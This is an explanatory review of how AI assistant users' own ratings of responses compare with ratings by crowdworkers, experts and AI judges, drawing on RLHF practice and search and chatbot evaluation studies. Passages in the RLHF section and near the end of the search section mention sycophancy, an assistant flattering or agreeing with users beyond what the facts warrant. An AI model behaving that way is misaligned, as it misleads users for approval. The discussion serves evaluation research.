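# How users' own ratings of AI assistant responses differ from outsiders' ratings

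## What is being compared when a user and an outsider rate the same response?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained to answer people's requests. In part of that training, people compare responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones those people prefer. Developers also use such comparisons to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Very often, the person comparing the responses is not the person who made the request.

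The choice of rater matters only if the user and the outsider would judge the response differently, and they might, because each has advantages the other lacks. The user usually knows why they made the request, while the outsider has only its wording. But the outsider may know more about the subject, may read more carefully, and isn't the person the assistant would be flattering.

### How a rating becomes training

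The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company took prompts that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and added some that its contractors wrote. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses produces six comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the contractor preferred.

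OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a second language model that gives any response a single number as its score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual mathematics, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

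If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the winner. An 88% chance for A therefore gives a penalty of about 0.13 if A won and about 2.1 if B won. In the last stage, developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly, with a further penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

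The formula takes a prompt and a response and produces a score, with no record of who supplied the label. If the labeller misread what the prompt's author wanted, the label is still used in training as if it were correct. How much harm this does depends on whether such misreadings vary randomly or tend in the same direction.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, told them to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and had them skip prompts that were too unclear. They still warned that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so a labeller's guess at what a user meant could differ from what the user did mean. The contractors' preferences were also the main measure of the finished model, so a misreading they shared could go unnoticed in both training and testing.

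The sources of preference data have become more mixed since then. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the data for the most popular models, usually through vendors who deliver it in weekly batches. Applications also collect preferences directly from users, with thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers side by side. In many pipelines, a language model now compares the responses. People outside the companies that build the latest models do not know what balance of human and AI labels goes into them.

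It is still an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. Lambert traces the question to John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. People may reward an assistant for flattering them, and a stranger has less reason to reward that flattery. But a separate labeller is hard to arrange for a conversation of several turns, which has to continue in real time and would have to wait for the labeller at every choice between responses.

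### Own ratings and outside ratings

A user's own rating of a response comes from the person who wrote the prompt or held the conversation, while an outside rating of the same response comes from anyone else. They also appear in papers as first-party and third-party ratings, or online and offline ratings.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to "write a message to my landlord saying the heating has broken again" and sees two responses. One is a firm letter that lists the earlier faults, mentions the landlord's duty to make repairs and sets a deadline. The other is three friendly lines asking when someone could come round. An outsider might well choose the letter, which is more complete and would serve most people whose heating keeps failing. The tenant chooses the friendly lines because the lease is up for renewal next week and the landlord has not yet decided, which the prompt doesn't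 mention. It would be odd to call either choice a mistake, because the outsider was judging which response better answered the prompt, while the tenant also had to consider which one they could send.

Outside raters can be people or language models. Crowdworkers are people paid by the task, usually without special knowledge. Expert raters are chosen for their knowledge of the subject or their training in the rating task. An AI judge is a language model prompted to rate responses in place of a person, and a simulated user is a language model told to act and rate as one particular person would.

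Users' own ratings are scarcer, at least in public. Some come from arenas, public sites where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Others come from participant-rated datasets, for which researchers recruit people to write prompts and rate the responses. In one of the larger datasets, *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries chose topics, talked to 21 models and scored the answers. The researchers steered some of the conversations toward personal values or controversial subjects, so PRISM is not a sample of what people ordinarily ask.

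### What changes along with the rater

Replacing the tenant with a stranger changes at least four things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One obvious difference is that the user knows the purpose of the request. Researchers can give outsiders some of this knowledge in writing. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of an imagined user along with a coding prompt and two responses, and judged which response served that person better. They were told that correctness was not the criterion. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues used a similar method for search results in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025). They fixed the written account of what a query meant, so that assessors who shared an account also shared an interpretation. This method only supplies what someone thought to write down, and a description of a tenant, for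 example, might well leave out the lease.

The user has also lived through the conversation, while the outsider only reads it. Suppose the assistant misunderstood the tenant twice before producing the three lines. An outsider can read the failed attempts, but the tenant spent ten minutes on them and may be annoyed, or relieved. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework that separates the process of working with a model from its final output, the first-person view from the third-party view, and quality from preference. Enjoyment of solving a crossword with a model's help is a first-person preference about the process. The accuracy of the completed crossword is a third-party measure of quality, which anyone with the solution can check. The paper also notes that readers can dislike a kind of story while granting that it is good, so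 two raters may differ simply because one reported a preference and the other judged quality.

Either the user or the outsider may know more about the subject. A programmer asking about their own code may know far more than a crowdworker does. A tenant who asked for a firm letter would probably not notice if it cited a housing rule that did not apply, but a housing lawyer would. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, separated expertise from authorship in search evaluation by using three groups of judges. "Gold" judges had created the search topics and were experts in the task, "silver" judges were experts who had not created the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic creators. Comparing gold with silver tests the effect of authorship, and comparing silver with bronze tests the effect of expertise.

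The last difference is payment with quality control. An employer can give paid labellers written guidelines, slip in test questions with known answers, and dismiss people who click at random. A user who meets two answers in the middle of a task owes nobody a careful choice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, put this in a formula. Let p be the share of people in general who would prefer response A, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The chance that this user picks A is then

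1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If 80% of people would prefer A, a fully attentive user picks it 80% of the time, a half-attentive one 65% of the time, and one who clicks at random 50% of the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from how often they favour the stronger of two models, then discard the labels of inattentive users. But p, the share who would prefer A, describes people in general, so a careful user with unusual needs, whose choices split evenly between the two models, would look just like a careless one.

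Paid raters aren't neutral either. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) found that people who label search results for a living show fatigue, anchor on earlier items and favor items on the left of the screen.

### Why most studies cannot say which difference matters

Most comparisons change several factors at once. If a researcher gives a paid specialist an arena visitor's prompt and the two answers, the specialist differs from the visitor in purpose, expertise and payment. When their ratings disagree, the researcher can't tell from that alone which difference was responsible.

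Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, came closer to isolating the effect of having written the query. They asked people who already worked as paid search assessors to submit a query from their search history that they had made for personal reasons. Weeks later, each assessor compared two pages of results for that query and for five randomly chosen queries from the collection. Assessors were always told to pick the side "you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query", and nothing on the screen showed whose query it was. Pay, training and interface therefore stayed the same, and only authorship varied. However, people who make a query tend to know why they made it and also to know more about its topic, and this design can't separate the effects of the two.

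Search researchers started with assessors because they could not realistically find the person behind a logged query and ask for a rating. Researchers with chat logs have the same problem, so many recruit participants and tell them what to ask for. These participants are only partly users, because they have the conversation themselves but the experimenter chooses its purpose. Russell and Grimes, in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, gave people both kinds of task. One assigned task was to imagine that they had just moved house and needed the nearest branch of a named grocery chain. For the self-chosen task, they searched for something they were "genuinely interested in finding". People spent longer on their own searches, which suggests that an invented need does not engage them in the same way.

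Some cases fall in between. Participants in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) wrote their own questions, but about a selected topic, with at least three questions and 90 seconds on each. Their ratings count as users' own ratings under the definition above, though they had less of a real purpose for asking than the tenant did.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is item-level agreement: how often two raters give the same verdict on the same response or pair. A raw percentage can mislead, because two people who ignored the responses and tossed coins would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

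kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose A half the time and agree on 75% of pairs. By chance they would both choose A on a quarter of pairs and both choose B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If both raters had chosen A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.22.

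Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for chance agreement and can be used with more than two raters. The ordinal version of alpha also counts nearby scores on a scale as partial agreement. The choice of statistic can change the result considerably. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored the correctness of a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and the same scores gave an alpha of 0.69 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, because the raters often gave neighbouring scores.

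Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If an outsider scored every response exactly one point below the user, their scores would correlate perfectly but never match.

None of these numbers generalizes well from one study to another. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the variation to how ties are treated and part to which systems are compared, since raters agree less when the systems are close in quality. People also contradict their own earlier ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. This kind of inconsistency sets a noise ceiling, the highest agreement two raters could reach given how unreliable each is.

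System-level agreement measures how closely two groups' rankings of models match after many verdicts are averaged. It can be high even when item-level agreement is no better than chance. Suppose users prefer model X to model Y in 60% of conversations, and outsiders also prefer X in 60%, but the two groups' preferences are statistically independent across conversations. The groups will agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of conversations. That is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Over a thousand conversations, both groups will still almost certainly rank X first, by about the same margin. The outsiders' ratings would therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but would not help predict which answer a given user wanted.

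Averaging ratings preserves the ranking of models when the differences between raters have nothing to do with which model wrote the response. For example, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes translation raters who disagreed about whether the same error was minor or major, but a rater who is equally harsh on every system doesn't change the ranking. A preference for long answers would not average out if one model wrote longer ones. In search, Parry and colleagues found that the overall ranking of systems held when the assessors changed, but some models dropped substantially. Reward models train on individual pairs of responses, so agreement on individual items matters more directly for them, although random errors partly average out there too.

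The main kinds of study differ in how much of this they can separate.

| Kind of study | What it can isolate | What stays tangled |
|---|---|---|
| One paid pool rates its own and other people's queries blind, as in Chouldechova and Mease | Authorship, since pay and interface stay the same | Knowing the purpose and knowing the topic |
| Authors, other experts and novices judge the same items, as in Bailey and colleagues | Expertise among strangers; authorship among experts | Knowing the purpose and having defined the topic |
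| Outsiders rate a finished conversation that the user has already rated | The total gap | Potentially all four differences |
| Experts judge pairs that arena visitors voted on | The gap between casual users and specialists | Purpose, expertise and payment |
| AI judges or simulated users predict own ratings in a dataset such as that of Kirk and colleagues | How far text and a user profile predict own ratings | Missing context and the judge's own biases |
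| Outsiders rate with and without a written purpose | The part of the purpose that fits in a description | Whatever the description leaves out |
| The same people judge the same pairs twice, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Inconsistency within one person | Carelessness and real changes of mind |

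## Do people judge results for their own search queries better than strangers do?

Search companies faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. To test whether a change improves a search engine, they pay assessors to judge results for queries that other people typed, and rarely ask the people who typed them. Saracevic (2008) reviewed half a century of search tests in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* and found that researchers used the person who asked the question less often than any other kind of judge.

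The experiment by Chouldechova and Mease is the most direct test, because the same paid assessors judged results for both their own queries and other people's. On average, the owner of a query was better than a stranger at telling good results from bad ones, but the advantage was small and nearly disappeared in one test.

### Two pages of results, one deliberately worse

Chouldechova and Mease collected 23,530 queries by inviting a large pool of American assessors, seven times over 19 weeks, to contribute one query each. Over the next seven weeks they ran six blind tests on subsets of these queries, sending each query to its owner and five strangers. Assessors saw two pages of ten results side by side and could choose the left page, the right page or neither.

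Testing whether owners judge better than strangers requires a standard other than the owner's opinion, because a stranger can never outscore an owner who is right by definition. In five of the tests, Chouldechova and Mease created such a standard by making one page worse on purpose. They assumed that Google's own ordering is better on average than any reshuffled version, so they built the worse page by moving results around or by taking them from further down the list. In one test they deleted the third word of the query, so that "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" became "Chase Freedom double warranty", and used the results for the shortened version. A judgment scored +1 for choosing the better page, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse page.

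The last three columns of this table give the fewest judgments needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better page, and how much that number falls when query owners do the judging.

| Test | Better page | Worse page | Owners | Strangers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's result 1, then 12 to 20 | Result 1, then 42 to 50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Results 1 to 10 | The same ten, with two from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% |
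| 3 | Results 1 to 10 | Results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12 to 20 | The same page with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| 5 | Results 1 to 10 | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Owners had the higher average score in all five tests, by between 0.003 and 0.049 on the scale from −1 to +1. The difference was statistically significant in tests 1, 2 and 5 but not in tests 3 and 4. A gap of 0.049 would result if about five more judgments in every hundred went to the better page instead of to "no preference", or if half that number switched from the worse page to the better one. In test 1 owners mainly gave fewer neutral answers, while in test 5 they made fewer wrong choices. The test 5 result makes sense because the person who included "Mastercard" in a query presumably knew why they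 had done so.

Such a small gap can still save a lot of money. For a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, the number of judgments has to exceed

(1.96 × s / m)²

where m is the average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. In test 5 this came to 24 owners or 43 strangers, and (43 − 24) / 43 is 44%. A team that could afford only 30 judgments would therefore expect a clear answer from owners and an inconclusive one from strangers. An owner who picks the better page where a stranger would have picked the worse one helps twice, by raising m and by lowering s.

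The saving could in principle be much larger for subtle changes. Chouldechova and Mease illustrated this by setting 1.96 × s to 1. If strangers average 0.03 and owners 0.07, the formula requires about 1,111 strangers but only 204 owners. But in Test 4, their own subtlest comparison, either group would have had to provide more than a thousand judgments, and using owners saved just 11%.

Memory may explain part of the owners' advantage. In tests 2, 3 and 5 the better page was Google's ordinary top ten, which the owner had probably seen when they first searched. Chouldechova and Mease designed test 1 to rule this out by replacing everything below the first result on both pages. Owners still did significantly better in that test, so its 21% saving is more convincing than the 44% saving in test 5.

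However, the design probably misses some of what owners know. It counts owners as correct only when they choose the page that would suit people in general, so an owner with an unusual need who rightly preferred the "worse" page would be marked wrong. Chouldechova and Mease also encouraged assessors not to submit highly personal queries, whose purpose may be hardest for a stranger to guess.

The sixth test compared two real versions of Google's search algorithm, and nobody knew which was better. Paid assessors had earlier judged the change fairly negatively, but measurements from live traffic were much more neutral. In the experiment, strangers also rated the change negatively, while owners rated it close to neutral, and the difference between the two groups was significant. This is the only one of the six tests whose ratings can be compared with the behavior of ordinary users, and the owners'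 ratings were closer to that behavior. However, Chouldechova and Mease did not disclose the change or the traffic data, and they admitted that this left the argument unconvincing.

### Why the ranking of systems barely moved

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) seems to have found the opposite. Voorhees worked at NIST, the US standards institute, which runs an annual series of search evaluations called TREC. Research groups submit systems, and assessors judge the documents those systems retrieve for a shared set of topics. In one round, the assessor who wrote each topic judged the documents first, and two other assessors then rejudged a sample.

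The person who wrote a query and a second assessor often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Voorhees found that, of the documents at least one of them had called relevant, both had called 42% relevant with one set of second assessors and 49% with the other. These figures are too high, according to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012). The sample included about 91% of the documents that the query writer had marked relevant but only 14% of the rest, so it left out many documents that only the second assessor would have accepted. Correcting for this lowers the figures to about 30% and 35%.

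Yet the ranking of the 33 systems hardly changed when Voorhees swapped one person's judgments for another's. NIST gives the average Kendall's tau between the rankings as 0.938. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.938 means that only about 16 of the 528 pairs, or 3%, would switch order. Voorhees acknowledged in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the systems' absolute scores did depend on the assessor, but the tests were meant to compare systems.

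Chouldechova and Mease's data show why the two findings are compatible. In all five tests with a deliberately worse page, strangers also preferred the better page on average, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Their preference was not strong, but averaged over enough judgments, it would have picked the same winner as owners every time. A company testing small changes to one search engine will notice the need for extra judgments, but a conference ranking 33 systems over 48 topics may not.

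The assessors who wrote the TREC topics made them up as part of their job, so they were also not much like people with a real need. They also wrote down what each topic meant. According to the notes for "hubble telescope achievements", for instance, pages only about the telescope's repairs did not count. A second assessor who read those notes knew much of what the topic's author knew.

Without such notes, strangers can imagine quite different people behind a query. Parry and colleagues had academics judge results for queries from Bing's logs, including "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One annotator pictured someone who wanted to know the prognosis for a brother or sister with cerebral palsy. The other pictured a medical reader who knew the terms and needed only the specific types, and so rejected nearly everything. Their agreement on this query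 was barely above chance. System rankings still had an average tau of 0.897, but the study only replaced strangers with other strangers, as the people who had typed the queries took no part.

### Does a written description close the gap?

In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (2016), Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues gave strangers descriptions of real search needs. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they had recently made or were about to make, including the background and what would make a page relevant. For 16 of these searches, the person who had described the search and five strangers judged the same 15 web pages.

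Strangers agreed with the query's owner 79% of the time. Agreement was 84% for questions with a single answer, such as when the original Vienna State Opera House was completed, and 75% for open questions, such as what led to the recession of 2008. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.545 among all six judges and 0.526 among the five strangers alone. Adding the owner did not reduce agreement, which suggests that strangers given a good description judge results much as the owner does.

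A written description of what the owner was looking for may not be enough for strangers to judge pages as the owner would. If each stranger disagreed with the owner independently on 21% of pages, a majority vote of five strangers should match the owner on about 93% of pages. In fact the majority matched on 79%, no better than a single stranger. Some of the disagreements will be the owner's own mistakes, and others will be over borderline pages. But owners also knew things that they had not written down. Many had already read about their topic, and whether a page told them anything new sometimes affected their judgment. One participant wondered whether to judge as the person who had needed the information or as an experimental subject following the description. If owners often chose to follow the description, the study will have understated how much their judgments differ from strangers' judgments.

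Strangers also found judging harder, were less confident, and went back to the description more often. Their self-rated knowledge of a topic did not predict how well they agreed with the query's owner.

In more specialized subjects, a judge's expertise seems to affect system rankings more than whether the judge created the topic. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 33 topics from the study by Bailey and colleagues. When other experts replaced the topic creators, tau was 0.96 or 0.94, depending on how the researchers scored the systems. When non-experts replaced them, it fell to 0.73 or 0.66, so roughly 14% to 17% of system pairs changed order. Bailey and colleagues concluded that non-experts may not be an adequate substitute. The organizers of the following year's evaluation took this warning seriously and gave outside judges the final response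 to each enquiry as well as the original email (*Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track*).

However, expertise isn't enough if judges don't take care. In their own study of health searches, Palotti and colleagues compared rankings based on paid medical students' judgments with rankings based on other people's. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.67 to 0.75 for laypeople and 0.64 to 0.81 for unpaid medical students, who judged as a class exercise under strict time limits. When a few of the paid students' judgments were swapped for one another, tau stayed at 0.90 or above.

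### Choosing an AI labeller by its agreement with searchers

Averaging assessors' ratings can't remove a misunderstanding they all share. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of a searcher who types a query to reach a particular website. If assessors don't realize this, they won't reward the engine for putting that site first.

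At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, Thomas and colleagues collected a limited set of searchers' own ratings and used it to choose a language model to label search results. Employees and contractors doing their normal searches, along with members of the public, marked results as good, neutral or bad at or close to the time they needed the information. Microsoft staff sometimes reviewed these marks afterwards. The ratings produced about 2.5 million pairs, from about fifty countries, in which the searcher had preferred one result to the other. The researchers then looked for the model and instructions that best reproduced those preferences.

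Thomas and colleagues report accuracy relative to Bing's typical crowdworkers. Bing's best crowdworkers were 19% more accurate, its employees 24% and GPT-4, then among the most capable models available, 28%. GPT-4 also cost a twentieth as much as the typical crowd. The typical crowd's own accuracy isn't given, so these figures don't show how often GPT-4 agreed with searchers. But because the standard was searchers' own ratings, the comparison could show that GPT-4 predicted them better than employees did. If employees' labels had been the standard, every disagreement between employees and GPT-4 would have counted against GPT-4.

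The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. When Thomas and colleagues tried 42 paraphrases on a public TREC collection, kappa with the topic authors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they could see no obvious reason why one wording beat another. Without some ratings from the people who had the information need, a developer would have no good way to tell which wording to trust. Choosing the best wording and measuring its success on the same data can overstate how well it works, but this does not seem to have been a serious problem. In repeated tests on the public collection, the paraphrase that did best on one half of the documents beat the original wording on the other half 989 times out of 1,000.

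When Bing retrained parts of its ranking system on the labels, it gained about as much improvement as it normally made in six months. Some search researchers still object to using LLMs to label results. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), which came out of a keynote talk at a workshop on the subject, argues against it. Thomas and colleagues warn that a search engine could adapt to the quirks of the model that labels its results. They also expect lower accuracy on ordinary logged queries, because their test data described what each searcher wanted and their topics did not call for personal or private information.

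### From ranked links to written answers

Some of this should apply to AI assistants. The person who writes a prompt still knows why they wrote it, and strangers who rate enough answers should still recognize a large difference in quality between two assistants. Bing's method of checking outside raters against a sample of users' own ratings can also be applied to assistant responses.

The owner's advantage may differ in size between search results and assistant responses. A page of ten links can cover several meanings of a query, so a stranger who guesses the wrong meaning may still choose the right page. A written answer usually reflects only one interpretation. A search for help with the landlord message could return both formal and friendly templates, but an assistant writing the message has to choose a tone. A wrong guess about the tenant's situation should therefore make a stranger's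 rating less accurate for the message than for the search results. But a prompt has room for more explanation than a typical search query, and some users will state their purpose.

Users' own ratings may also deserve less trust when an assistant has written the answer. Sycophancy is less of a worry in search, because nobody wrote the listed pages to please one particular searcher. Thomas and colleagues count any departure from the searcher's label as an error, which is reasonable if the question is what the searcher wanted. The same standard would count the housing lawyer's objection to the tenant's letter as the mistake. They also note that even in search, people can be "swayed by distracting captions or unreliable results".

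Chouldechova and Mease avoided this problem by making one option worse on purpose, which could also work for assistants. A researcher could have a model answer a prompt with and without one of its details, then see whether the prompt's author or a stranger is more likely to prefer the answer to the full prompt.

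## How closely can people reading a finished conversation reproduce the user's rating?

Someone reading a finished conversation has more information than someone who sees only a query. If the tenant answers a first draft with "too formal, we get on well", a later reader learns something the original request left out. So outsiders ought to have a fair chance of working out what the user wanted and whether they got it.

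People reading a finished conversation can reproduce the user's rating only roughly. Most of the correlations between users' and outsiders' ratings of conversations fall between 0.3 and 0.45. The clear exception is a correlation of 0.76 for short commands to a voice assistant, where outsiders rated one reply at a time. Nearly all the direct comparisons involve older systems, including a 2019 version of Alexa, chatbots from 2020 and 2021, and GPT-3. In two of the studies, a hidden person played the part of the machine.

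### Real questions, with people playing the assistant

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected 1,131 conversations over 45 days from November 2021. The users were 51 students and staff at a university, who typed their own questions into a chat site. Twenty-five people imitating an AI system wrote the replies, because the researchers did not think any existing system could do the job well enough. They had to look up their answers online rather than rely on what they already knew. After each conversation, the user rated every turn and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4.

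Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, read finished conversations and graded them in the same way, putting themselves in the user's place as far as they could. In the main comparison, the median of the three outsiders' grades matched the user's grade for the whole conversation 33% of the time. Merging the top two grades, "satisfactory" and "highly satisfactory", raised this to 62%, so about four in ten of the mismatches were between those two grades.

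The match over all conversations was probably higher than 33%. Chu and colleagues also sort conversations by how many of the three outsiders agreed. When all three gave the same grade, the user gave it too in 62% of cases. When only two agreed, the user gave their grade in 48%. These two groups cover more than 85% of conversations, so the overall match must have been at least about 41%. The 33% must come from a harder subset, most likely the conversations that the outsiders had disagreed about. With the top two grades merged, users agreed with a unanimous trio 91% of the time and with a two-to-one majority 68% of the time.

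Chu and colleagues then tried to get the outsiders to agree. They first told each trio only that its members had disagreed, then showed them one another's grades, and finally brought them together to talk. On the five-grade scale, Fleiss' kappa among the outsiders rose from −0.13 to 0.96. (A negative kappa means less agreement than chance, which is expected when conversations are picked for disagreement.) Agreement with the user barely changed, rising from 33.3% to 34.6%, or from 61.6% to 62.9% with the top grades merged. These percentages are consistent with a set of 159 conversations, which would mean the outsiders matched the user on only two more conversations after reaching near-perfect consensus.

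One reason is that the discussions mostly reached the same result as a simple majority vote would have. A lone outsider with a low grade sometimes persuaded the other two, and did so more often than a lone outsider with a high grade. One of the paper's authors, who read all the outsiders' reasons and then decided alone, did slightly better than the discussions, at 38% and 66%. Some of the remaining gap may come from inconsistency in the users' own grades, which discussion among outsiders could not remove. But the result is evidence against the idea that outsiders miss the user's view mainly because each makes random mistakes.

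Some users grade more generously than others, so Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently and checked whether the outsiders put them in the same order. The outsiders did so in 71% to 77% of pairs before any discussion, depending on how the researchers combined the three opinions, and in 71% to 72% afterwards. Comparing pairs is closer to how a reward model uses ratings, although the two conversations in each pair began from different questions.

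### What the readers of the transcripts missed

Chu and colleagues examined each of the 33 conversations in which the user's and the outsiders' ratings differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Eight of those users had complained that the answers were too short to be useful, and three that they were too long to read through, so tolerance for length was the most common explanation. Two users objected to slow replies, two to one-sided answers, one to an aggressive tone and one to out-of-date information. Another eight left no comment.

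A reader would probably be more forgiving of thin or slow replies, because they don't need the answer and don't have to wait for it. But the people typing these answers had to search the web while the user waited, so short and slow replies were probably more common than they would be with a present-day assistant. Users now might well complain that replies are too long instead.

Users' grades did not always reflect what they thought. In one of the 33 cases, the user had given the conversation a high grade but suggested the same improvements as the outsiders.

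Chu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fu, Yilmaz and Lipani that also found weak agreement between users and crowdworkers but broadly similar patterns in their ratings. The conversations in that study used questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, so crowdworkers not knowing the users' purpose can't fully explain the weak agreement.

### Ranking chatbots is easier than matching their users

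Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, had outsiders re-rate conversations from an existing dataset of 1,920 chats with four chatbots. The original participants had each received an emotion and a situation to act out, chatted for six turns, and then rated the chatbot. In October 2023, three crowdworkers read each chat and answered the same questions.

For individual conversations, the crowdworkers' ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.32. The crowdworkers hardly agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, even after the researchers discarded a quarter of the assignments for poor work.

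GPT-4, reading the same conversations, reached a correlation of 0.58. It didn't necessarily understand the participants better. Raters who disagree that much with each other can't correlate strongly with anyone, and GPT-4 had detailed instructions that Svikhnushina and Pu designed to approximate users' ratings.

Agreement looked far better when scores were averaged over many conversations. For whole systems, the crowdworkers' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the participants' scores. Pearson correlation uses the size of the scores, so it will be high as long as the clearly bad chatbots score clearly low. Spearman correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.61 and not statistically significant. The reported significance level suggests that these figures rest on eight averages, for four chatbots in happy and unhappy situations. Outsiders could tell the strong chatbots from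 the weak ones, but it isn't clear that they could rank chatbots of similar quality.

Participants rated chatbots differently depending on whether the situation was positive or negative, and this difference was larger for some chatbots than for others. The crowdworkers' ratings showed no sign of either effect.

Noise alone doesn't seem to explain this. The F statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the random variation around it, fell from 258 to 85 for the difference between chatbots. For the effect of the emotional situation, it fell from 43 to 0.87. If it had shrunk in the same proportion as the first, it would have been about 14, which would still have been significant. A developer relying on these crowdworkers would have picked a good chatbot without learning that people's experience of it depended on what they talked about.

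### Short commands to Alexa

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a small study at Amazon, reports the highest agreement. Eight people used Alexa to achieve 30 goals set by the researchers. For half the goals, they rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5. For the other half, they rated the interaction so far after each reply. Three outsiders per task then listened to the recordings and gave the same kind of rating.

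When outsiders rated single replies, their average rating correlated with the user's at 0.76, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.94. When they rated the interaction so far, the correlation with users fell to 0.32 and the correlation among outsiders to 0.20. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the last two figures as 0.36 and 0.26.

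The drop occurred because users often switched goals in the middle of a session, say from playing music to cancelling an appointment. To rate "so far", an outsider had to decide where the current goal had started, and outsiders barely agreed on that (kappa 0.16). They didn't have to decide this when rating a single reply.

Single replies were also close to the easiest case for outside raters. A command such as "cancel my 7pm event if it is raining" largely makes clear what a good response would do. The rating scale defined each score, down to taking a point off for extra turns. The outsiders could also hear what happened next, and were told to consider whether the user got frustrated or rephrased the request. A contractor comparing two fresh responses for a preference pair can't hear a next turn. So 0.76 is better read as what outsiders can do with a clear goal and hindsight than as a typical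 figure, and with only eight users it is not very precise.

### What it is like to be in the conversation

Outsiders may also differ from users because they haven't used the system themselves. He, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017). Two players each had a private list of friends, with details such as school and employer, and chatted to find the one friend on both lists. One player was a crowdworker, and the other was a second crowdworker, a rule-based program or one of two neural networks. The crowdworker then scored the other player from 1 to 5, and at least five outsiders did the same from the transcript.

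The crowdworkers who had played rated human partners 4.2 for cooperation, the better neural network 3.8, the rule-based program 3.5 and the weaker network 3.4. Outsiders' ratings, in the same order, were 4.0, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.8. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings was 0.8 points among the players and 0.2 among the outsiders.

The comments help explain why. Players' main complaint about the rule-based program was that it didn't listen or understand. Outsiders gave credit for asking plenty of questions and answering promptly, and gave less weight to whether the questions were useful. When outsiders judged how human a player seemed, they often relied on things like "hiya" and abbreviations. Players cared more about whether their partner repeated itself or ignored what they had just said.

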